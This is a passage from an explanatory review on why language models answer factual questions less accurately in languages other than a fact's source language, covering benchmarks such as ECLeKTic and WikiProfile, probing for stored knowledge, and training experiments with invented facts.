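# Whether language models fail to use stored facts because of language-specific retrieval routes

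## The question, and how the gap between languages is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers the program computes with, so the model can answer factual questions without consulting a search engine or document. Researchers call what it can answer this way its parametric knowledge. How well a model answers depends on the language of the question, even when the fact has nothing to do with language. For example, Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded in 1992, and its only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for the founding year. The model answered correctly in Hindi and often wrongly in Hebrew.

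The training text contains this fact mainly or only in Hindi, so Hindi is its source language. Hebrew is a target language, meaning another language in which someone asks about the fact. The cross-lingual gap is the drop in accuracy from the source language to the target language.

Three explanations could account for the wrong answer in Hebrew. The model may never have stored the fact during training, so that any correct answer is a lucky guess. It may have stored the fact in a form tied to one language, so that the Hindi name leads to 1992 but the Hebrew name does not, which is usually called compartmentalization. Or it may have stored the fact in a form open to any language, but the retrieval route from a Hebrew question, meaning the steps from question to answer, works only some of the time or only with extra computation.

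Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the fact is absent, the model needs more training text, and if the fact is stored in a Hindi-only form, the model needs to be trained differently. If the route to the fact is unreliable, a better way of asking might be enough. The last two explanations can both be true. A model with compartmentalized storage could hold the year in a Hindi-only form and still answer in Hebrew by taking the extra step of translating the question into Hindi first.

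### What happens between question and answer

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. How the text is cut depends on its script, or writing system. Hindi uses Devanagari, Hebrew has its own alphabet, and English and Indonesian share the Latin one. A name such as Kreeda Bharti therefore becomes entirely different tokens in Hindi and in Hebrew, whereas an Indonesian name can often be written the same way in English.

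The tokens then go through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that list and the lists at earlier positions, then adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In normal use the pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

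A route through the model can hinder retrieval in three ways. One arises within a single pass through the layers. Starting from Hebrew spelling, the model has to identify the right organisation, then the year, then a form of the year that suits a Hebrew sentence, all before the last layer. Every token passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is, so the extra work causes errors rather than added time or expense. An error occurs when one step finishes too late for the next to use its result.

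Many current models write out their thinking before the final answer, and a user can count the tokens this takes. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a set of factual questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote an average of 265 thinking tokens when the question was in the source language and 316 when it was in a target language, or 19 per cent more.

The remaining source of extra computation is repetition, for instance asking ten times and keeping the most common answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) measures the computation each method uses by counting all input and output tokens per question across every attempt. That total combines reasoning with repetition, which is sensible for a budget, but it does not measure the computation inside a single pass.

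### ECLeKTic

Measuring the gap requires facts that appear in a model's training text in only one language. Nobody outside the companies can search the training text of the leading models, so researchers use a stand-in. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used the July 2023 version of Wikipedia. For each of twelve languages, they sampled 100 articles that had no counterpart in the other eleven, had at least 200 characters, and received at least 100 views during 2023. One example, from Google Research's announcement of *ECLeKTic*, is the Sarwadharma inscription, which has an article only in the Indonesian Wikipedia.

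Gemini then wrote a question and an answer from the first ten sentences of each article, and human annotators checked them. The annotators removed questions about general knowledge, such as scientific facts, and added any context a foreign reader would need. For example, they specified that a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" referred to the Israeli version. After translation into the other eleven languages and a second human check, 384 questions remained, or 4,608 counting every language version. The source languages are unevenly represented, with 64 questions from Hindi and 16 from German. All the questions are closed-book, meaning the model gets only the question.

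The benchmark has two scores. Take each question together with each language in which it appears, and call the pair a success if the model answers correctly both in that language and in the source language. Then:

- overall score = successes ÷ all pairs
- transfer score = successes ÷ pairs whose source-language answer was correct

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions in the source language, and carries 39 of them into a given target language, scores 39 per cent overall and 65 per cent on transfer for that language. A weaker model that answers ten and carries over nine scores 9 and 90. The transfer score alone can therefore flatter a model with little to transfer. (Piratla and colleagues use the name "transfer score" for what is here the overall score, a trap for anyone comparing the papers.)

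In the first round of tests, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, 41.6 per cent, with a transfer score of 65.0. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives its accuracy in the source languages, about 64 per cent. Olmo 2 7B, a small open model, scored 1.6 overall and 17.2 on transfer. Goldman and colleagues also tested seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The overall score rose with size, but the transfer score largely levelled off from 14 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the larger models improved mostly by recalling more facts in the source language.

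Goldman and colleagues use Wikipedia coverage as a stand-in for what a model saw in training. They assume that every tested model saw the chosen articles, probably many times, and that a topic with no article in a language is hardly discussed in that language. These assumptions, which they state openly, are reasonable on average but can fail for single facts. One Hindi-sourced question concerns Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, and Piratla and colleagues found the name on English and Korean web pages as well as Hindi ones, so a model may answer correctly in English without any transfer from Hindi. *LiveCLKTBench*, a benchmark from 2026, instead uses recent, dated events and checks them against what the model can already answer. Its results across five languages still show uneven transfer, which is weaker between distant languages and often better in one direction than in the other.

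### Other ways of measuring

Early systematic tests, such as X-FACTR in 2020 and mLAMA in 2021, used fill-in-the-blank sentences in many languages to probe smaller models for facts about people, places and other entities. In 2023 Qi and colleagues measured accuracy separately from consistency, the tendency to give the same answer in different languages, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more consistent.

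*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same fill-in format on a larger scale. Its dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, with three wordings per language. Each fact is a triple, such as a person, the relation "city of birth", and a city. Because the facts are widely documented, CLIKE tests whether a model answers consistently across languages more than whether it can recall in one language a fact documented mainly in another.

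*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests local knowledge in 31 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote 500 questions from frequently visited Wikipedia pages on locally relevant topics, and translators put the non-English questions into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the mother tongue effect as accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English. It was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o.

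A simpler test is to ask only which country something belongs to. For *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 800 such questions about subjects from 13 countries, including cities, artists, politicians and festivals, and put each into 13 languages, for about 10,000 items in total. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when the question was in Arabic but failed to when it was in English, Hindi or Swahili. Llama-3-70B got 2.4 per cent of questions wrong in the language associated with the country and 9.9 per cent wrong in other languages. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 4.6 and 25.8 per cent.

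Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as knowledge locked in linguistic silos, but the question format means that guessing could explain at least part of the difference. A model that has no information about Al Shashai and guesses a country where people speak the language of the question will often be right in Arabic and wrong in Swahili. Such guessing is less likely to succeed when the answer is a year or a personal name, as in ECLeKTic.

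### How large the gap is now

Bajpai and colleagues published the most recent ECLeKTic figures in June 2026, covering twenty model settings. The table below shows some of these results, including those for the newest models they tested. The last column is their own measure, explained after the table.

| Model | Accuracy in target languages (%) | Gap to source language (points) | Transfer score | HAT score |
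|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, default thinking | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 52.3 | 13.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

For the Gemini and Claude models, the gap is around 8 to 13 points. The 95 per cent intervals are wide (7.4 to 13.5 for Claude Opus 4.7), and the measured gap also depends on the prompt and grading. Bajpai and colleagues report a gap of 6.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Piratla and colleagues report accuracies of 59.9 and 49.0 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark, a gap of 10.9. Their figures imply gaps of 6.0 points for GPT-5 and 13.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Differences of two or three points between models deserve little weight.

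The bottom row of the table shows a worse problem with the raw gap. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, has almost no gap because it answers hardly any questions correctly in any language. Across the twenty settings, the gap tends to widen as accuracy in the source language rises, so a model can improve in every language and still appear to get worse at transfer.

The transfer score has a less obvious defect. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, in every language. Its gap is zero, but it will get only half of the questions it answered correctly in the source language right in the target language, so its transfer score will be 50. In general, if S and T are the rates at which a model answers a given question correctly in the source and target languages, the expected transfer score is the average of S × T divided by the average of S, expressed as a percentage.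 This is below 100 whenever answers are uncertain, even if S and T are equal for every question. A transfer score of 65 therefore does not mean that the model cannot retrieve 35 per cent of the facts in the target language.

Bajpai and colleagues propose a hardness-adjusted transfer score, or HAT, to get around both defects. They ask each question ten times in each language, plot the success rate in the target languages against the success rate in the source language, and fit a straight line through zero. The slope of that line is the score. Gemini 3 Flash scores 84.6, which means it succeeds in target languages at roughly 85 per cent of its source-language rate on the same question. By this measure GPT-OSS-120B transfers nearly as well as Gemini 3 Flash but has fewer facts to transfer. The method takes ten times the computation and gives wider error margins. Bajpai and colleagues also found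 that two multilingual reasoning benchmarks are close to solved by the same measure, while progress on ECLeKTic has stalled. They consider the stall of limited practical importance, since a deployed model can usually search the web. But search would hide the evidence of how a model stores and reaches its facts.

ECLeKTic's twelve languages all have a substantial presence on the web. The loss can be far greater for languages with much less text, as *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026) found. It tested models on 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, with each question put about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on American statistics fell from 50.2 per cent in English to 26.6 in Yorùbá. On Nigerian statistics it fell only 9 points, from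 a much lower start. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 fell from 28 to 24 per cent on the Nigerian set, GPT-5.6 from 28 to 22, and Grok 4.6 from 29 to 19. With 100 questions per language, differences of a few points are not meaningful (GPT-5.6 did better in Igbo than in English), but over all eight models accuracy clearly fell more on the statistics they knew better in English.

### Why a wrong answer cannot settle the matter

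Suppose Gemini answers the Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti with 1985 instead of 1992. It may have guessed because the correct year is absent from its weights, or because the year is stored in a form it can reach only from Hindi. It's also possible that the route from Hebrew works four times in ten and this was one of the failures.

The correct answer in Hindi makes it unlikely that the fact is absent from the model, at least where a lucky guess is improbable. It does not distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict success in Hindi and failure in Hebrew. When a model fails in every language, the fact may be absent, or the retrieval route may be poor from every language. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from failures across all five languages that most of the Nigerian statistics are missing from the models. That is likely, because the web has so little coverage of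 these figures, but the errors alone don't prove it. Comparisons of the same question in two languages, such as those in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), have the same limit.

Counting a fact as present if the model produces it in any language helps separate facts the model lacks from those it fails to produce for other reasons. On CLIKE, four models of about 7 billion parameters completed 42.5 per cent of the facts correctly in at least one language, against 27.6 per cent in their best single language and 11.8 per cent on average across all thirteen languages. Many errors in a given language therefore involve facts that the model can produce in another. The 42.5 per cent figure probably overestimates what the models hold, because thirteen languages with three wordings each give a model 39 chances to produce the right answer, sometimes by luck.

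Changing one part of the task at a time narrows the possible explanations further, but only partly. Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions in the Nigerian languages and let the models answer in English. Accuracy moved by less than two points in every language, which supports the conclusion that writing the answer in Yorùbá is not the main obstacle. They concluded more broadly that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not have the fact. But the question was still in Yorùbá, so the retrieval route could have failed at the start, when the model had to work out what the question was about.

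Goldman and colleagues measured how giving Gemini 2.0 Flash more information changed its transfer score, which was 62.3 with no help. Naming the source language in the prompt raised the score to 70.0, adding the title of the source article raised it to 75.8, and supplying the article text raised it to 96.0. The score with the article text rules out a general inability to read the question or phrase the answer in the target language. The gains from the two hints show that the model could retrieve some of the facts it had otherwise failed to use, so those facts were not simply absent. However, naming Hindi, for example, could raise the score either by giving access to a store that only Hindi can reach or by making retrieval from a store shared by all languages more reliable.

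Errors can also come from outside the model, such as from a mistranslated question. Piratla and colleagues traced one persistent disagreement to a question about the Rock Basement festival, whose name had been translated into Chinese as "Rock Cellar". Restoring the proper name removed the error.

Compartmentalized storage and an unreliable route predict different patterns when the model answers the same question many times. If the year is stored so that only Hindi prompts can retrieve it, a hundred Hebrew attempts should scatter over years that seem plausible for an Indian organisation, without favouring the correct year, 1992. If the route is unreliable, some attempts should return 1992, and the wrong answers may cluster near it, as they do for Kreeda Bharti.

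## Tests of whether a model has stored a fact

Comparing a hundred Hebrew answers about Kreeda Bharti is useful only if the model has stored the year 1992 somewhere in its weights. Nobody can simply look up a fact in the weights, because training produces no index of the facts stored in them.

Researchers use two methods to test whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to produce when asked. One is to make the question easier by supplying the text that surrounded the fact in training, then check whether the model answers correctly. The other is to read the model's internal state as it processes a candidate answer, and check whether that state separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does. Results from both methods suggest that models store a good deal more than they produce when simply asked, though each method can overstate the difference.

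### Finishing the article

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the text surrounding a fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, treats a fact as a link between two entities in a Wikipedia article, a subject and an object that the article mentions later. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

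The storage test gives the model the article's text up to just before the object of the fact and has the model continue it, which is close to the conditions of training. A second version keeps the opening text but ends with a direct question, because a model trained for conversation may continue a passage plausibly without naming the object. Neither version contains the answer, unlike the article text that Goldman and colleagues supplied.

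To test recall, they take the context away and ask four questions, two direct and two reverse, with one of each pair close to the article's wording and the other more conversational. The model answers every task eight times. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge, and only the correct and incorrect ones count towards the grade:

- g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

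Three correct answers, one incorrect and four unusable ones therefore give a grade of 0.75. Two definitions follow:

- a fact is encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two context tasks
- a fact is known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions

Models do the context tasks with thinking turned off, because a model that reasons might work out the object from other facts. They answer the four questions both with and without thinking.

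Every fact then falls into one of five profiles. In the Oasis example, a model has an encoding failure if it cannot finish the article's sentence and misses at least one of the four questions even with thinking. It has a recall failure if it finishes the sentence but still misses at least one question with thinking. If it finishes the sentence and answers all four questions, it has direct recall when it does so without thinking, and recall with thinking when it needs to think first. Lastly, a model may fail to finish the sentence but answer all four questions after thinking, perhaps by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there. Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding, though they allow that their context tasks may have missed a stored fact.

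The facts came from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out entities that might serve as the objects of facts, wrote the questions, and used web search to find questions with more than one good answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed a check. After a final human check, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten tasks: the two context tasks, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI produced about 4.5 million answers. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

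### Most facts encoded, many not recalled

The table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the thirteen models, in per cent.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
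| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the benchmark. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode but cannot directly recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and thinking reduces this to 11 to 12 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 per cent, but recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent, since the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

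In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) infer that improving factual accuracy may now depend more on helping models use what they already store than on making them bigger or training them on more data. That is a fair reading for the kind of fact WikiProfile contains, but it doesn't apply to facts with little web coverage, such as the Nigerian statistics that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

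The difference between storing a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. A fact with an article in only one language is usually rare too, so some apparent failures to recall facts across languages could be the ordinary difficulty of recalling something obscure.

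Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. With multiple-choice questions, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equal for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link between the two parts of a fact in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in the reverse direction. Earlier work on this "reversal curse" often took it to mean that a model trained on "A is B" never learns the link from B back to A.

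Multiple choice is weak support for that conclusion, because a model can often answer by elimination. One WikiProfile item asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Knowing Without Naming*, using a related task in which a model reads a definition and picks the matching word. They replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition fairly well. Models chose the substitute 28 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. When the right word was among the options, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. Recognition therefore gives some evidence of what a model has stored, but a raw multiple-choice score overstates how much.

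### What thinking recovers

With thinking, the models trained to think could correctly answer questions about 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but about at most 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was poorest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which closed most of the gap between the two directions. Calderon and colleagues take the larger effect on encoded facts as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

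The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts is suggestive, but two features of the design make it look clearer than it is. First, the strongest models have very few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro has about forty, and thinking recovered about six of them, so the percentage for that group could easily have been quite different. Second, the cut-off for counting a fact as known is 0.5. An encoded fact may have missed it by a single answer on a single question, while a fact the model could not produce even in context is likely to be far below it. Any small improvement would then move many more encoded facts than unencoded ones past the cut-off.

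Asking again would also recover some facts. Xia and colleagues tested this with words that a model had failed to name in 21 attempts. Given 20 more attempts with the same prompt, the model named about 11 per cent of the English words. Running WikiProfile's four questions a second time without thinking would show how much of the recovery comes from repetition. Repetition probably doesn't explain most of it, since the models trained to think also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. The Gemma models, which think only when a prompt tells them to, became less consistent.

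### One task out of two, four questions out of four

A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues defend the stricter standard for knowing because one successful reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas dependable knowledge should survive a change in the question's wording or direction. But this difference in standards by itself produces a gap between how many facts count as encoded and how many count as known.

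If a model gets a fact right 60 per cent of the time on every task, with or without context, and gives eight answers per task, it has a 59 per cent chance of a grade above 0.5 on any one task. It will then pass at least one of the two context tasks 84 per cent of the time, and all four questions 12 per cent of the time. Most such facts would count as encoded but not known, although they are no harder to recall without the article.

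When Calderon and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.99, so that every gradable answer to a task had to be right, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The imaginary fact would pass that test only about 3 per cent of the time. These models must therefore produce most of the real facts almost every time they see the article's opening, and they really do worse when they see only a question.

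GPT-5 directly knows about 65 per cent of the facts it encodes, which leaves a gap of 35 per cent. About half of that gap comes from adding questions in the reverse direction. Both context tasks ask for the object, but two of the four questions ask for the subject. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 misses 17 per cent. This smaller figure is the relevant one for a comparison with ECLeKTic, which uses a single question in each language.

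### Whether the context gives the answer away

A model might complete the article correctly without having stored the fact, because the preceding hundred words or so narrow the possibilities. The WikiProfile pipeline is meant to screen out such cases. Its instructions to Gemini rule out "South Africa" as an object in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg, since anyone could guess it. But the same instructions rate "tennis player" as an excellent object after the words "is a British professional", where a reader who had never heard of the man would have a reasonable chance of guessing right. Later checks kept only about a third of the candidates, and may have removed many of the guessable ones.

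The smallest model's results give a rough idea of how often guessing succeeds. Gemma 3 1B writes fluent English and saw the same contexts, but it passed the encoding test on 14 per cent of the facts. Understanding the contexts is evidently not enough to guess most of the answers. A stronger model could still guess more of them because it has more related knowledge. A direct check would run the same tasks on articles about events too recent for the model to have seen. Every success there would be a guess, and the rate could be subtracted. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to outputs, makes the general complaint that tests of outputs and tests of internal states "rarely ground their conclusions" in what a model saw during training.

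A hint can also help a model remember an answer and narrow its search at the same time. In word-naming experiments, Xia and colleagues gave a model the first letter of an English word after it had failed 21 times to name the word. It then named 62 per cent of the words, against 11 per cent when it tried again without a hint and 5 per cent when the letter was wrong. One Qwen model answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of unilateralism, then got it right in all 20 attempts once it had the letter u. A single letter cannot teach a model a word, so the word was in the weights. The experiment could not establish whether the letter triggered a memory or merely let the model search its vocabulary for a word that fitted both the definition and the letter. The same doubt applies to an article's opening, which is a much richer hint. The letter method seems to work only for words, as it recovered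 2 per cent of 300 items of other kinds.

There is also evidence that simply placing prose before a question changes how a model answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had memorised, such as a false capital city, and recorded which version the models repeated. Unrelated prose could have the same effect as coherent supporting text, and question wording alone shifted reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. WikiProfile should therefore include a version in which the model reads an equally long opening from another article. If that also helped, part of the encoding score would not depend on the fact's original context.

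The finding on wording seems to contradict Calderon and colleagues, who ran 104 statistical comparisons between their literal and conversational questions and found no significant difference. However, their questions had no false statement competing with memory, and they compared overall success rates. If one wording helped with fifty facts and the other with a different fifty, the comparisons would show no difference, so individual facts may depend on wording more than this result suggests.

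### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge without reference to any single answer. They take a question and a list of candidate answers, some correct and some wrong, and give every candidate a score. They then pair each correct candidate with each wrong one:

- K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score ÷ all pairs

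A random scorer gets a K of about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. By design, K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores may use any of the intermediate computations that lead to them. If the best internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

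They used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model would produce the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model replies "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer.

The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained separately while the model stays unchanged. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state at one layer, after the model has processed a question and an answer, to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions that the model could already answer, each paired with the right answer and with a wrong one drawn from the model's more erratic outputs. They used both answers to the same question because, if the right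 answers came from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe could learn to detect whether the model has information about the topic, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one question.

The test used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, a model generated 1,000 answers at random, and another model judged them. The reference answer was missing from the list for 64 per cent of questions, and was added in those cases.

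In one question, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The scores for the six candidates were as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
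| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma would usually say BMW if asked directly, but the probe ranks the two correct answers, both Volvo, above all four wrong ones.

Across all twelve combinations of model and subject, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, equivalent to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5, for example, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. Repeated sampling is therefore an imperfect test of storage too, since it can miss facts that a probe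 detects.

### Whether the probe adds something of its own

A probe has to be trained, so it might learn facts in training that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this problem by removing training questions that also appear in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was an answer in the test, and vice versa. The probe is a weighted sum trained on 2,000 other questions, so it cannot have memorised who makes the B58.

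The probe can, however, learn what correct answers tend to look like. It had 2,000 labelled examples to learn from and the external scores had none, which gave it an advantage. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied the usual set-up, where a probe predicts whether a model's written answers are right. They found that ten simple features of the visible text did as well as probes on internal states or better. The B58 example may have the same problem. Both correct candidates share the word "Volvo" with the question and none of the wrong ones does, so a scorer that looked only for a shared word would also get eight out of eight.

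Villuri and colleagues raise a further objection from an experiment on logic. A very small Qwen model had to say whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own output probabilities for yes and no already scored 0.89, so the probe revealed less hidden knowledge than its score suggests. The model always answered yes because these probabilities all fell on the yes side of the cut-off, and shifting the cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. This objection has less force against K, which depends only on the order of the candidates, because moving a cut-off doesn't change that order.

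Probes may also respond to how hard a question is, which other models' internal states can reflect equally well. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes using a different model's internal states predicted this about as well as probes using the model's own. On factual questions where the two models differed in correctness, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent, but they had no advantage on mathematics. K compares answers to the same question, so difficulty cannot inflate it directly, but a comparison between models would still be a useful control. If Mistral's states ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as Gemma's own did, the ranking would be weak evidence of what Gemma in particular had stored.

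A high score also doesn't always mean that an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that the states behind some false answers largely overlap with those behind true ones. BMW does make a B58, so a state that reflects recall could favour that answer even where it is wrong.

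A perfect K is also a weaker result than it sounds, because K measures only the order in which the probe ranks the answers and ignores its confidence. For the B58, the probe gave its top candidate a 46.5 per cent chance of being correct, so it rated every answer on the list as more likely wrong than right. The probe is also applied after the model has read each candidate, so it tests whether the model's state changes in a way that indicates whether the supplied answer is correct, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

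Even with these objections, the probe results are good evidence that some correct answers are more firmly linked to the question inside a model than its output suggests. The 40 per cent figure depends too much on the choice of scorers to serve as an estimate of how much knowledge is missing from a model's output, and it comes from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. WikiProfile gives better evidence for large models because it measures their output and needs no trained component.

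### What a comparison of languages would have to add

Both studies asked their questions in English, so neither compares languages. The finding that GPT-5 encodes 95 per cent of WikiProfile's facts cannot be applied to facts whose only article is in Hindi. Xia and colleagues tested both English and Chinese, but with different words from different dictionaries, so the hint's smaller effect in Chinese (30 points, against 50 in English) is not a cross-lingual gap.

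For Kreeda Bharti, the context task would have to use the Hindi article, cut off just before the year. The fact would count as encoded if the model completed the text reliably and a control for guessing scored low. The tester would then have to ask the bare question in both Hindi and Hebrew. Without the Hindi question, an ordinary failure of recall would look like a failure to retrieve the fact across languages, and ordinary failures may well be the larger problem. In the ECLeKTic results of Bajpai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash missed about 31 per cent of questions in the source language and only 8 percentage points more in the target languages.

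It would also be useful to prompt the model with a Hebrew translation of the article's opening. The translation resembles nothing in the training text, so failure would not show that the fact is absent. Success would show that the model can retrieve the year from a Hebrew passage, and that the Hebrew question alone had given it too little context.

The rules for passing would need to be the same in every language. WikiProfile's requirement that a model succeed on all questions becomes very strict if it covers all languages. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing in each of ECLeKTic's twelve languages, it would pass in all twelve only 28 per cent of the time.

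Internal scores need even more care. An answer's probability shrinks with each token, and the same name may take three tokens in one script and eight in another, which would make the answer look less accessible for reasons unrelated to memory. A probe trained on Hindi examples might fail on Hebrew ones because the internal states are arranged differently, even if the year is equally present in both. Training the probe on Hebrew examples avoids that problem, but it could then learn what correct Hebrew answers look like. At a minimum, such a study would need a baseline given only the answer's text and a list of correct answers with every accepted spelling in each script.

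Even a perfect result on the Hindi article would show only that the model had stored the year. The repeated attempts in Hebrew would still be needed to test whether a Hebrew question can retrieve it.

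## Whether training stores a fact once or separately in each language

Whether a model stores Kreeda Bharti's founding year in a shared form or a Hindi-only one depends on its training, including how often the year appeared in the training data and in which languages. Outsiders cannot check this for Gemini, but researchers who train their own models can control it. However, the models in these experiments are small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

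### Invented facts at known rates

For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent 2,048 facts, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and each language, they generated 200 to 300 short texts that state or imply the fact, such as forum replies and advertisements. They also generated five multiple-choice questions with four options each, such as whether Arqous is extracted from celery, carrot, parsley or spinach stalks.

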